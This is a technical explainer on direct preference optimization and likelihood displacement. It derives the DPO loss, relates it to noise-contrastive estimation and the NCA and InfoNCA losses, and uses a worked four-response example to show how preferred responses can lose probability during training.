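# Why contrastive preference objectives can lower the probability of preferred responses

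## What do preference objectives train, and what is likelihood displacement?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a human or AI rater has marked one response as better. Training widens the gap between the probabilities that the model gives to the two responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate reward model to such comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. Many variants followed, and those that set one response against another are called contrastive objectives.

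In many training runs with these objectives, the better response becomes less likely than it was before training. The gap between the two responses still widens because the worse response's probability falls even more. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect likelihood displacement.

### Probabilities, fine-tuning and preference pairs

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

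$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Such products get small quickly. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Researchers therefore use the natural logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. The log-probability of that response is about −10.5, and a more negative number means a less likely response.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good responses by raising their log-probability. Its objective doesn't include bad responses, and their log-probability can rise too. When Pang, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on correct solutions to school maths problems (*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, 2024), the log-probability of incorrect solutions to the same problems also rose and stayed close to that of the correct ones.

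A preference pair supplies the missing bad example by including both a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ to the same prompt. (Papers also call them chosen and rejected, or winner and loser.) The responses may be sampled from the model being trained (on-policy data) or come from elsewhere, such as a published dataset (off-policy data). The rater's label only ranks the two responses, so both may be poor or both excellent.

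To turn preference labels into a training objective, RLHF and DPO usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In this model, every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a rater picks $y^+$ over $y^-$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It equals $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

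### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues has four steps. It starts from the existing RLHF objective of achieving a high reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model as it was before preference training, usually after SFT.

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

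The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over responses sampled from the trained model, of the log of the ratio between the trained and the reference probability. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

The second step solves this problem exactly:

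$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\bigl(r(x,y)/\beta\bigr)$$

The best model $\pi^*$ multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. It is optimal because the objective can be rewritten as $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The solution is hard to use directly because computing $Z(x)$ requires an infeasible sum over every possible response.

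The third step takes logarithms and solves for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The fourth puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. Everything left is computable from the two models' probabilities. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, the loss for one pair is

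$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right)$$

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is the implicit reward of a response, and their difference is the margin. At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so both implicit rewards and the margin are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. As the margin grows, the loss approaches zero. The cancellation that makes DPO practical also removes the only term that tied rewards to an absolute level. This causes the underdetermination that the theory of noise-contrastive estimation describes.

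In the original objective, a large $\beta$ keeps the model near its reference. In the loss, the margin is $\beta$ times the change in the gap between the two log-probabilities, so a margin of 2 requires the gap to widen by 20 at $\beta = 0.1$ and by 200 at $\beta = 0.01$. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the size of the change at the optimum. If three raters out of four favour $y^+$, perfect training multiplies the reference model's ratio of preferred to rejected probability by $3^{1/\beta}$, which is 3 at $\beta = 1$ and about 59,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. However, most datasets record only one verdict per pair, and for such a pair the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it has no minimum at any finite margin.

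### Likelihood displacement

A margin can grow because the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, or because both become less likely but the rejected one falls faster. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, report a clear case of the latter. They trained GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, on 100 pairs of responses from a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected ones from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap between them grew from 11.7 to 128.6. At $\beta = 0.1$, this widening adds about 11.7 to the margin, and a margin of 11.7 puts the loss for a pair below 0.00001, close to its minimum of zero. Yet the preferred responses had become less likely by a factor of roughly $10^{26}$. The example is extreme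 because the model made so many passes over so few pairs, but preferred responses commonly become less likely during this kind of training.

Razin and colleagues define the effect for a whole dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Suppose training has reduced the loss, so that the final model has a lower loss than the initial one. Likelihood displacement has occurred if the average log-probability of the preferred responses is also lower:

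$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,y^+,y^-) \in \mathcal{D}} \ln \pi_{\mathrm{final}}(y^+ \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,y^+,y^-) \in \mathcal{D}} \ln \pi_{\mathrm{initial}}(y^+ \mid x)$$

For a single pair, likelihood displacement has occurred if $\ln \pi(y^+ \mid x)$ is lower at the end of training than at the start. This version can disagree with the averaged one because an average of logarithms gives great weight to steep falls, so a few preferred responses whose probabilities collapse can outweigh many whose probabilities rise a little. The definition applies to any loss that depends on the model through the difference $\ln \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \ln \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$, including DPO and variants such as IPO and SLiC.

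The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so if the two responses in a pair lose probability overall, other responses gain that amount. For a long response the amount is tiny, since a response with a log-probability of −247 already had a probability near zero. The change per token can be much larger. If the log-probability of a 100-token response falls by 61, each token keeps on average only a little over half its former probability, and other tokens gain the rest at each position. The DPO loss has no term for these other responses, so it does not directly constrain "how probability mass is redistributed over other outputs" (*Gradient-Gated DPO*, 2026).

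Whether the redistribution matters depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as opposite in meaning. Their simplest experiment shows both. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer with one token whether it agreed. After SFT, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03 (an average over ten runs), but the tokens that gained notably were benign variants of "Yes", in lower case or with a space in front. When OLMo-1B, a smaller model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They found the same kind of reversal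 in safety training, where probability moved from refusals to harmful answers.

The two labels leave out cases where the response that gains probability is somewhat worse than the preferred one, or better than it. A better response is plausible because a preference pair contains only two of an enormous number of possible texts. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, consider it very likely that some response outside the pair deserves a higher reward than either response in it. A fall in the preferred response's probability therefore doesn't prove that training made the model worse.

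### The first reports

The introduction of the original DPO paper correctly says that the update raises the *relative* log-probability of preferred responses. The paper's gradient analysis omits "relative" and says that the loss "increases the likelihood of the preferred completions" and decreases that of the others. Many readers took away the second description and expected to see both changes during training.

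In the first half of 2024, several groups found that DPO can instead lower the probability of preferred responses. Arka Pal and colleagues observed this and proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive. Pang and colleagues saw the log-probability of correct maths solutions decline under plain DPO while the margin over incorrect ones kept growing, especially when the model had already undergone SFT on the correct solutions. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), including two of DPO's inventors, showed the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses declining in a summarisation task and called the usual expectation a "surface level interpretation".

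*Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024) connected the fall with worse performance. DPO lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on coding, maths and reasoning tests from 46.5 to 44.5, and its score on LeetCode programming problems from 20.0 to 8.3. Two other methods raised the average, and under both, the implicit reward of preferred responses rose. The paper's explanation is that relative judgements are enough when many answers are acceptable, but mathematics has few correct answers, so making them less likely does more harm. This is a hypothesis based on comparing three methods that also differ in other ways.

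The probability of the preferred response does not always fall. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that both responses became less likely when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on one dataset. With a larger model, Mistral-7B, and a dataset whose paired responses differed more, the preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as expected. But once a preferred response starts to lose probability, it tends to keep losing it. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO for four passes over a set of summaries. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still described displacement as a critical issue for this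 family of methods.

### Displacement and ranking

Displacement is different from ranking the pair incorrectly, which means that the trained model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Either can happen without the other. In the GPT-2 example, displacement was severe even though the preferred responses were on average more likely than the rejected ones at both points. A model can also rank the pair incorrectly without displacement, for example if the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −90, and training moves them to −98 and −92. The preferred response has become more likely, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.4 and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.51, but the model still gives the rejected response the higher probability.

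This happens because the margin measures change from the reference model, which can start out giving the rejected response the higher probability. Chen and colleagues found that reference models often do, and that DPO rarely reverses the order even as the loss falls. On common preference datasets, most of the preference-tuned models they tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. Length explains part of the shortfall, since preferred responses tend to be longer, and longer texts have lower probabilities. Correcting for length raised the accuracy of four such models on one dataset from 40–42% to only 53–54%.

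A check of rankings or margins will therefore miss displacement. Detecting it requires comparing the log-probability of the preferred response before and after training. The questions to answer are why this log-probability falls when a rise would reduce the loss just as well, where the lost probability goes, and whether the responses that gain it are harmful.

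## What can a contrastive loss determine, according to noise-contrastive estimation?

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of two responses. Well before DPO, statisticians had worked out what can be determined about a probability distribution from such comparisons, starting with noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), which fits a probability model by training it to tell real data from artificial noise. The binary form of NCE classifies one sample at a time and recovers absolute probabilities, while the ranking form compares several samples and recovers only the differences between their scores. DPO is a special case of the ranking form, and NCA, a closely related method, comes from the binary form.

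### Telling data from noise

In *Noise-contrastive estimation*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) proposed the method for unnormalised models, which give every possible observation a positive score, but whose scores do not add up to one. Dividing each score by their total, the normaliser $Z$, would turn the scores into probabilities, but $Z$ is often infeasible to compute, like $Z(x)$ in the derivation of DPO.

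Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a model, cannot learn the normaliser as an extra parameter. Suppose the model is $\ln p_m(u) = \ln p_m^0(u) + c$, where $p_m^0(u)$ is the unnormalised score of an observation $u$ and $c$ is a learned parameter that stands in for $-\ln Z$. Maximum likelihood selects the parameters that make the observed data most probable. A larger $c$ makes every observation more probable, so $c$ would grow without limit.

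Noise solves this problem. In the longer account by Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models*, the researcher generates $\nu$ noise samples for each real observation, from a distribution $p_n$ that is known exactly. A classifier then has to tell which samples in the combined pool are real. If the model $p_m$ is right, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a sample $u$ is real:

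$$h(u) = \frac{p_m(u)}{p_m(u) + \nu\, p_n(u)}$$

Training adjusts the model, including $c$, to maximise the average log-probability of the correct labels:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \text{data}} \ln h(u) + \nu\, \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \text{noise}} \ln\bigl(1 - h(u)\bigr)$$

The best $c$ is finite because a larger $c$ still improves the first term but worsens the second by making the classifier classify noise as data.

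The terms for a single observation show why the best model has the right absolute probabilities. An observation $u$ with true probability $p_d(u)$ contributes $p_d(u) \ln h(u) + \nu\, p_n(u) \ln(1 - h(u))$ to the objective. This is largest when $h(u) = p_d(u) / (p_d(u) + \nu\, p_n(u))$, which requires $p_m(u) = p_d(u)$. Suppose the pool contains equal amounts of data and noise, the noise distribution gives $u$ a probability of 0.01, and three out of four occurrences of $u$ in the pool are real. Then $u$ must be three times as probable in the data as in the noise, so its probability is 0.03. The calculation needs no sum over other observations because the known noise probability of $u$ sets the scale.

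Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the noise-contrastive objective has only one maximum, where the model matches the data distribution. The model's probabilities then sum to one, even though training does not enforce this. The proof requires the noise to have positive probability wherever the data do, because training provides no information about regions without noise samples.

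Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend noise that resembles the data, because a classifier can reject very different noise without learning much about the data's structure. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) notes that estimators of this kind can also become unstable when the two distributions overlap little. Gutmann and Hyvärinen also recommend using as many noise samples as the computer can handle. For a normalised model and noise distributed exactly like the data, the variance of the estimate is twice the theoretical minimum with one noise sample per observation, and 1.1 times the minimum with ten. With enough noise samples, the choice of noise distribution hardly matters.

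### Picking the true sample out of several

The ranking form gives the model one true sample $y_0$ and $K$ noise samples $y_1, \dots, y_K$ for the same input $x$, and trains it to pick out the true one. With a score $s(x,y)$ for each candidate, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,y_0)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{K} e^{s(x,y_k)}}$$

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) named this loss InfoNCE and used it to learn representations of data. Adding the same number $c(x)$ to every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^{c(x)}$, and the loss stays the same. The optimal scores are therefore

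$$s^*(x,y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_n(y)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is an arbitrary function of the input. More noise samples do not remove this freedom: the 2018 paper shows that $e^{s^*}$ is only proportional to the ratio of the two probabilities, whatever the number of candidates.

The loss does not determine $c(x)$, but *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2023) points out that one can still estimate it after training by sampling from the noise distribution. The true ratio $p(y \mid x)/p_n(y)$ has mean one under that distribution, so the average of $e^{s^*(x,y)}$ over many noise samples estimates $e^{c(x)}$.

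### Which form works for models with an input?

The original NCE learns one distribution with one normaliser. A language model has a separate distribution for every prompt, so an unnormalised version of it would need a separate normaliser $Z(x)$ for each. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, examined what this does to the two forms. They considered models of the form $p(y \mid x) = e^{s(x,y)}/Z(x)$ under two alternative assumptions:

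- The weaker assumption is that some setting of the parameters gives the true distribution once the scores for each input have been divided by that input's own $Z(x)$.
- The stronger assumption is that some setting gives the true distribution with the same constant in place of $Z(x)$ for every input. Such a model is self-normalised.

Self-normalisation is a demanding condition because it imposes one equation for each possible input. In language modelling, the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with context length, while the number of parameters stays fixed.

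Ma and Collins prove that the ranking form is consistent under the weaker assumption, meaning that its estimate converges to the true distribution as the data grow. The binary form is consistent under the stronger assumption but can be inconsistent under the weaker one. These results hold for any number $K$ of noise samples per observation, even one, given technical conditions such as scores that vary continuously with the parameters. As $K$ grows, both forms become more precise, and the gap between their mean squared error and that of maximum likelihood shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{K}$ for the ranking form and $1/K$ for the binary form.

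The binary form fails in a small counterexample with two equally common inputs and two labels. The exponentiated score is $\theta_1$ for the first label given the first input, and $\theta_2$ in the other three cases. The true values are $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 3$, so the normalisers are 4 for the first input and 6 for the second, and the first label has probability 1/4 given the first input. With unlimited data, the ranking form recovers this probability, but the binary form converges to $\theta_1/\theta_2 = 3/7$, which gives 0.30. The binary form distorts the ratio because it fits a single normalising constant, which cannot equal both 4 and 6.

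In practice, flexible networks can come close to self-normalisation. When Ma and Collins trained small neural language models on newspaper text with 1,600 noise words per true word, the binary form did better than the ranking form. For the smallest network, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 104.8 with the binary form and 110.6 with the ranking form. They took this as a sign that the networks had learned nearly constant normalisers. After they added a penalty that pushed every normaliser towards one, the ranking form did better for the two larger networks.

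The ranking form is consistent even though $c(x)$ is arbitrary, because the final step divides each exponentiated score by the sum over all labels, and this division cancels $c(x)$. The resulting distribution is correct only if the scores of all labels are right relative to one another. This holds in the proof because every label has a positive probability of appearing as noise and the data grow without limit. A ranking loss can thus determine a whole distribution, provided that its comparisons cover every possible output.

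### From the ranking form to DPO

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) derives DPO from this theory without the Bradley–Terry model. The reference model serves as the noise distribution and the optimal model $\pi^*$ as the data distribution. The formula for $\pi^*$ is the same as in the original derivation of DPO, except that a constant $\alpha$, the reward temperature, replaces $\beta$. The implicit reward keeps $\beta$ and is written $\hat r(y) = \beta \log \bigl(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$ from here on.

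The derivation begins with $K$ responses to a prompt, one sampled from $\pi^*$ and the others from the reference model, in random order. By Bayes' rule, the probability that response $i$ came from $\pi^*$ is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_i \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_j \pi^*(y_j \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j \mid x)} = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$. Each ratio contains the same factor $1/Z(x)$, so the normaliser cancels. The model in training makes its own guess with the same formula, using implicit rewards, and training brings the guess closer to the true probability.

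Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly, since finding it is the purpose of training. But an average over samples from $\pi^*$ equals a weighted average over samples from the reference model, with weights $e^{r/\alpha}/Z(x)$. Estimating $Z(x)$ from the $K$ responses at hand gives the loss that Chen, He and colleagues call InfoNCA:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}\, \log \frac{e^{\hat r(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r(y_j)}}$$

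The first fraction is a soft label, which divides the credit for being the best response among the candidates. For two responses with rewards of 8 and 7, the labels are 0.73 and 0.27 at $\alpha = 1$, and 0.99995 and 0.00005 at $\alpha = 0.1$. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, all the credit goes to the response with the highest reward. With two candidates, only one term remains:

$$-\log \frac{e^{\hat r(y^+)}}{e^{\hat r(y^+)} + e^{\hat r(y^-)}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\hat r(y^+) - \hat r(y^-)\bigr)$$

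This is the DPO loss. Like InfoNCE, it leaves a function of the prompt undetermined. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the optimal implicit reward in InfoNCA is $r(x,y)/\alpha + C(x)$, where $C(x)$ is that arbitrary function.

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the target $\pi^*$ also changes, concentrating all its probability on the highest-reward responses, however small their lead. This is the NCE counterpart of the DPO loss having no minimum when each pair has only one verdict.

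In *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive the same loss from maximum likelihood, using the rejected response to estimate the normalizing term. The maximum-likelihood loss for a preferred response is $-\hat r(y^+) + \log Z_\theta(x)$, where $Z_\theta(x)$ is the average of $e^{\hat r(y)}$ over all responses that a sampling distribution can produce. Since this average is infeasible to compute, they estimate it from the preferred response and a few sampled ones. With a single sampled response, treated as the rejected one, the estimate is $\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(e^{\hat r(y^+)} + e^{\hat r(y^-)}\bigr)$, and the loss is that of DPO plus a constant.

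### From the binary form to NCA

Chen, He and colleagues suspected that DPO lowers the probability of preferred responses because it adjusts only relative rewards. They therefore built a second loss, noise contrastive alignment (NCA), from the binary form.

This time there is one response $y$, which came with equal probability from $\pi^*$ or from the reference model. The probability that it came from $\pi^*$ is

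$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \pi^*(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}}{Z(x) + e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}}$$

With no second response to subtract, $Z(x)$ stays in the formula. The derivation deals with it in the same way as Gutmann and Hyvärinen did, by letting the learned score absorb it. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(y)}$ holds exactly, with no normaliser outside, then the model's estimate of the same probability is simply $\sigma(\hat r(y))$. Weighting samples from the reference model as before, and writing $w_i$ for the soft label of response $i$, gives

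$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}} = -\sum_{i} w_i \log \sigma\bigl(\hat r(y_i)\bigr) \;-\; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i} \log \sigma\bigl(-\hat r(y_i)\bigr)$$

The first term raises implicit rewards, most strongly for the best responses, and the second lowers all of them. For a preference pair, with $K = 2$ and $\alpha$ going to zero, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\hat r(y^+)\bigr) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma\bigl(-\hat r(y^+)\bigr) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma\bigl(-\hat r(y^-)\bigr)$$

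The preferred response appears in the lowering term too, because the derivation treats both responses as samples from the reference model.

With unlimited data, the optimal implicit reward is $r(x,y)/\alpha - \log Z(x)$, which contains no arbitrary function. It satisfies the self-normalisation condition that $e^{\hat r(y)}$ averages exactly one over responses from the reference model. The largest value of $e^{\hat r(y)}$ is therefore at least one, so the response with the highest reward has an implicit reward of at least zero. This means that, at this optimum, the best response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. InfoNCA and DPO have no such guarantee for their implicit rewards, because $C(x)$ can be any number.

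But self-normalisation alone doesn't prevent displacement. A language model's probabilities sum to one, so at $\beta = 1$ the ratio $e^{\hat r(y)} = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ averages one over the reference model, whatever the loss. A model trained with DPO therefore meets the condition as well as one trained with NCA. NCA differs in that its loss evaluates each response against the reference model separately. At smaller values of $\beta$, such as the 0.01 and 0.1 that Chen, He and colleagues used, the average of $e^{\hat r(y)}$ is below one for any model that differs from its reference. A language model then can't reach the theoretical optimum unless all responses have the same reward, so the proof applies to NCA only approximately.

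For a single pair, NCA has a definite target for the preferred response. Write $u$ for its implicit reward. The part of the loss that depends on $u$ is $-\log \sigma(u) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-u)$, and its derivative is

$$-\bigl(1 - \sigma(u)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(u)$$

This is zero when $\sigma(u) = 2/3$, so $u = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. The loss pushes the preferred response's probability up when $u$ is below this value and down when it is above. The rejected response's part of the loss keeps falling as its implicit reward falls, so there is no value at which the loss stops pushing its probability down.

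At $\beta = 1$, an implicit reward of $\log 2$ means that the preferred response has become twice as likely as under the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, it means $2^{10}$, or about 1,000 times as likely. The value $\log 2$ has little to do with how good the response is. With $K$ candidates instead of two, the same calculation gives $\log K$, because the loss treats the candidates as equal shares of the reference model's probability and assigns all of the target distribution's probability to the best one. Some responses cannot reach that reward because their probability is already too high to double, such as "Yes" in the experiment by Razin and colleagues, which started at 0.99.

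Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) also give the $\log 2$ optimum in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*. They warn that it treats the two scores as independent, although a neural network computes both with the same parameters. Their measurements still agree with the theory. They trained a speech model to prefer expert recordings to its own output, at $\beta = 0.1$. DPO lowered the average log-probability of the recordings by 0.348 per token, and none of the recordings they checked became more likely. NCA raised the average by 0.033, and 96% became more likely. Chen, He and colleagues saw the same contrast in text models, and NCA also gave better results in mathematics and coding.

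### An example with four responses

A model that can give only four responses makes the difference between the two losses easy to compute. Raters have preferred A to B, and C and D do not appear in the data. With $\beta = 1$, two trained models, called policies here, compare with the reference model as follows:

| | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C | D | DPO loss | NCA loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
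| Reference | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.201 | 1.113 |
| Policy 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.201 | 1.630 |

Policy 1 moves probability from B to A. Its implicit rewards are $\ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405$ for A and $\ln(0.10/0.30) = -1.099$ for B, so the margin is 1.504. Policy 2 moves most of the probability of both A and B to D. Its implicit rewards are −1.204 for A and −2.708 for B, so the margin is again 1.504. Both policies make A six times as likely as B, and the DPO loss is the same for both. If D is a harmful answer, policy 2 gives it two times out of three.

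NCA does distinguish the two policies. The terms for A add up to 1.040 at the start, 0.969 under policy 1 and 1.598 under policy 2. The term for B falls from 0.347 to 0.144 under policy 1 and to 0.032 under policy 2. Under policy 2, though, A becomes less likely, and its terms rise by more than B's term falls, so the NCA loss is higher than before training.

NCA's loss can improve while the preferred response becomes less likely. For example, a policy that lowered A from 0.40 to 0.30 and B from 0.30 to 0.01 would have an NCA loss of 1.14, well below the starting value. Chen, He and colleagues write that a fall in the preferred response's probability contradicts NCA's objective. More exactly, if two policies have the same B, NCA always gives a lower loss to the one whose A is closer to its target. NCA also does not constrain how probability is split between C and D. If policy 1 gave C 0.01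 and D 0.29, both of its losses would stay the same.

One more comparison would break the tie between the two policies under DPO. If raters had also preferred A to D, the DPO loss for that pair would be 0.511 under policy 1 and 3.135 under policy 2. This illustrates Ma and Collins's consistency result on a small scale. Relative comparisons can determine absolute probabilities when they include the responses to which probability could otherwise shift. The example doesn't show how much freedom remains with datasets of realistic size, or why training would end up near policy 2 when policy 1 has the same DPO loss without the added comparison.

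### Where the analogy strains

NCE recovers absolute probabilities because the noise comes from a known distribution. In the derivation of InfoNCA and NCA, that distribution is the reference model, and all the candidates are sampled from it. Real preference data often come from other sources. Chen, He and colleagues themselves used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses written by various language models and rated by GPT-4. The weights in the loss are correct only for samples from the reference model, so the theorems do not strictly cover such data.

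Another approach is to assume that the reference model is a mixture, with a fixed share of its responses coming from the distribution of preferred responses and the rest from that of rejected ones. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) describes an earlier method by Higuchi and Suzuki, direct density ratio optimisation, that makes this assumption. The mixture, the share and one of the two distributions together determine the other, so absolute probabilities become recoverable again. The fit reduces to logistic regression, as in NCE, but spikes in the gradient make training unstable.

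Noise-contrastive estimation is also supposed to use many noise samples, but DPO has only one rejected response per pair. Ma and Collins's theorem holds for a single noise sample per observation, but only because unlimited data eventually pair every input with every label. A preference dataset usually contains each prompt once, with two of the countless possible responses. Chen, He and colleagues found that increasing the number of candidates per prompt from two to four raised the average score of InfoNCA and NCA on two benchmarks from 81.9 to 83.5. Four is still far fewer than the 1,600 noise words used for Ma and Collins's language models, which had to choose only a single word.

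The rejected response is often similar to the preferred one. In one UltraFeedback pair, both responses answer a logic question with "It is not possible to tell". The preferred one claims 95% confidence, while the rejected one repeats the question first and claims 90%. Their ratings are 8.0 and 7.5, but as $\alpha$ goes to zero, the loss treats the preferred response as purely good and the rejected one as purely noise. Such similarity is desirable in classical NCE, and Chen, Liu and colleagues recommend it for preference training as well. They select rejected responses to which the current model gives a high implicit reward, since easily confused pairs produce larger updates. That argument doesn't account for a neural network's shared parameters, through which lowering the probability of one response can also lower that of a similar one.

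In *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025) extend the DPO loss to compare one human-written text with several synthetic alternatives, usually eleven. They argue that any reasonable language model can already tell human text from noise, so their loss, unlike NCE, trains the model to do so better than the reference model does. Success at this task therefore reflects how the model has changed from the reference, whereas NCE's classifier is meant to learn the data distribution itself.

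The most important difference is that an unnormalised scorer, such as the separate reward model in RLHF, can shift all its scores for a prompt by an arbitrary $C(x)$ without changing the ranking or the distribution after normalisation. A language model can lower the implicit rewards of only some responses, such as the two in a pair, and those of others must then rise. Going from policy 1 to policy 2 divides the probabilities of both A and B by five. This leaves the DPO loss unchanged, but D gains all 0.56 of the probability that A and B lose.

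## Does the loss require the preferred response to fall, or only allow it?

In the four-response example, policies 1 and 2 had the same DPO loss, although the probability of the preferred response A rose under one and fell under the other. If raters compare every response with every other, the loss has only one optimum, which fixes the probability of each response. Real datasets contain few comparisons, so the loss has many optima, and the preferred response's probability rises in some and falls in others.

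### When raters compare everything

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, study the DPO loss over all possible pairs, which they call the population-based loss. For one prompt it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pop}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \mu}\Bigl[\, p(y_1 \succ y_2)\, \log \sigma\bigl(\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2)\bigr) \Bigr]$$

Here both responses come from a distribution $\mu$, and $p(y_1 \succ y_2)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. The loss for a pair is lowest when $\sigma(\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2))$ equals that probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this happens when the two implicit rewards differ by the same amount as the true rewards. If $\mu$ can produce every response, each implicit reward must then equal the true reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. InfoNCE does not determine this constant,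 but here it is fixed because a language model's probabilities must sum to one. The only optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, the solution of the RLHF objective.

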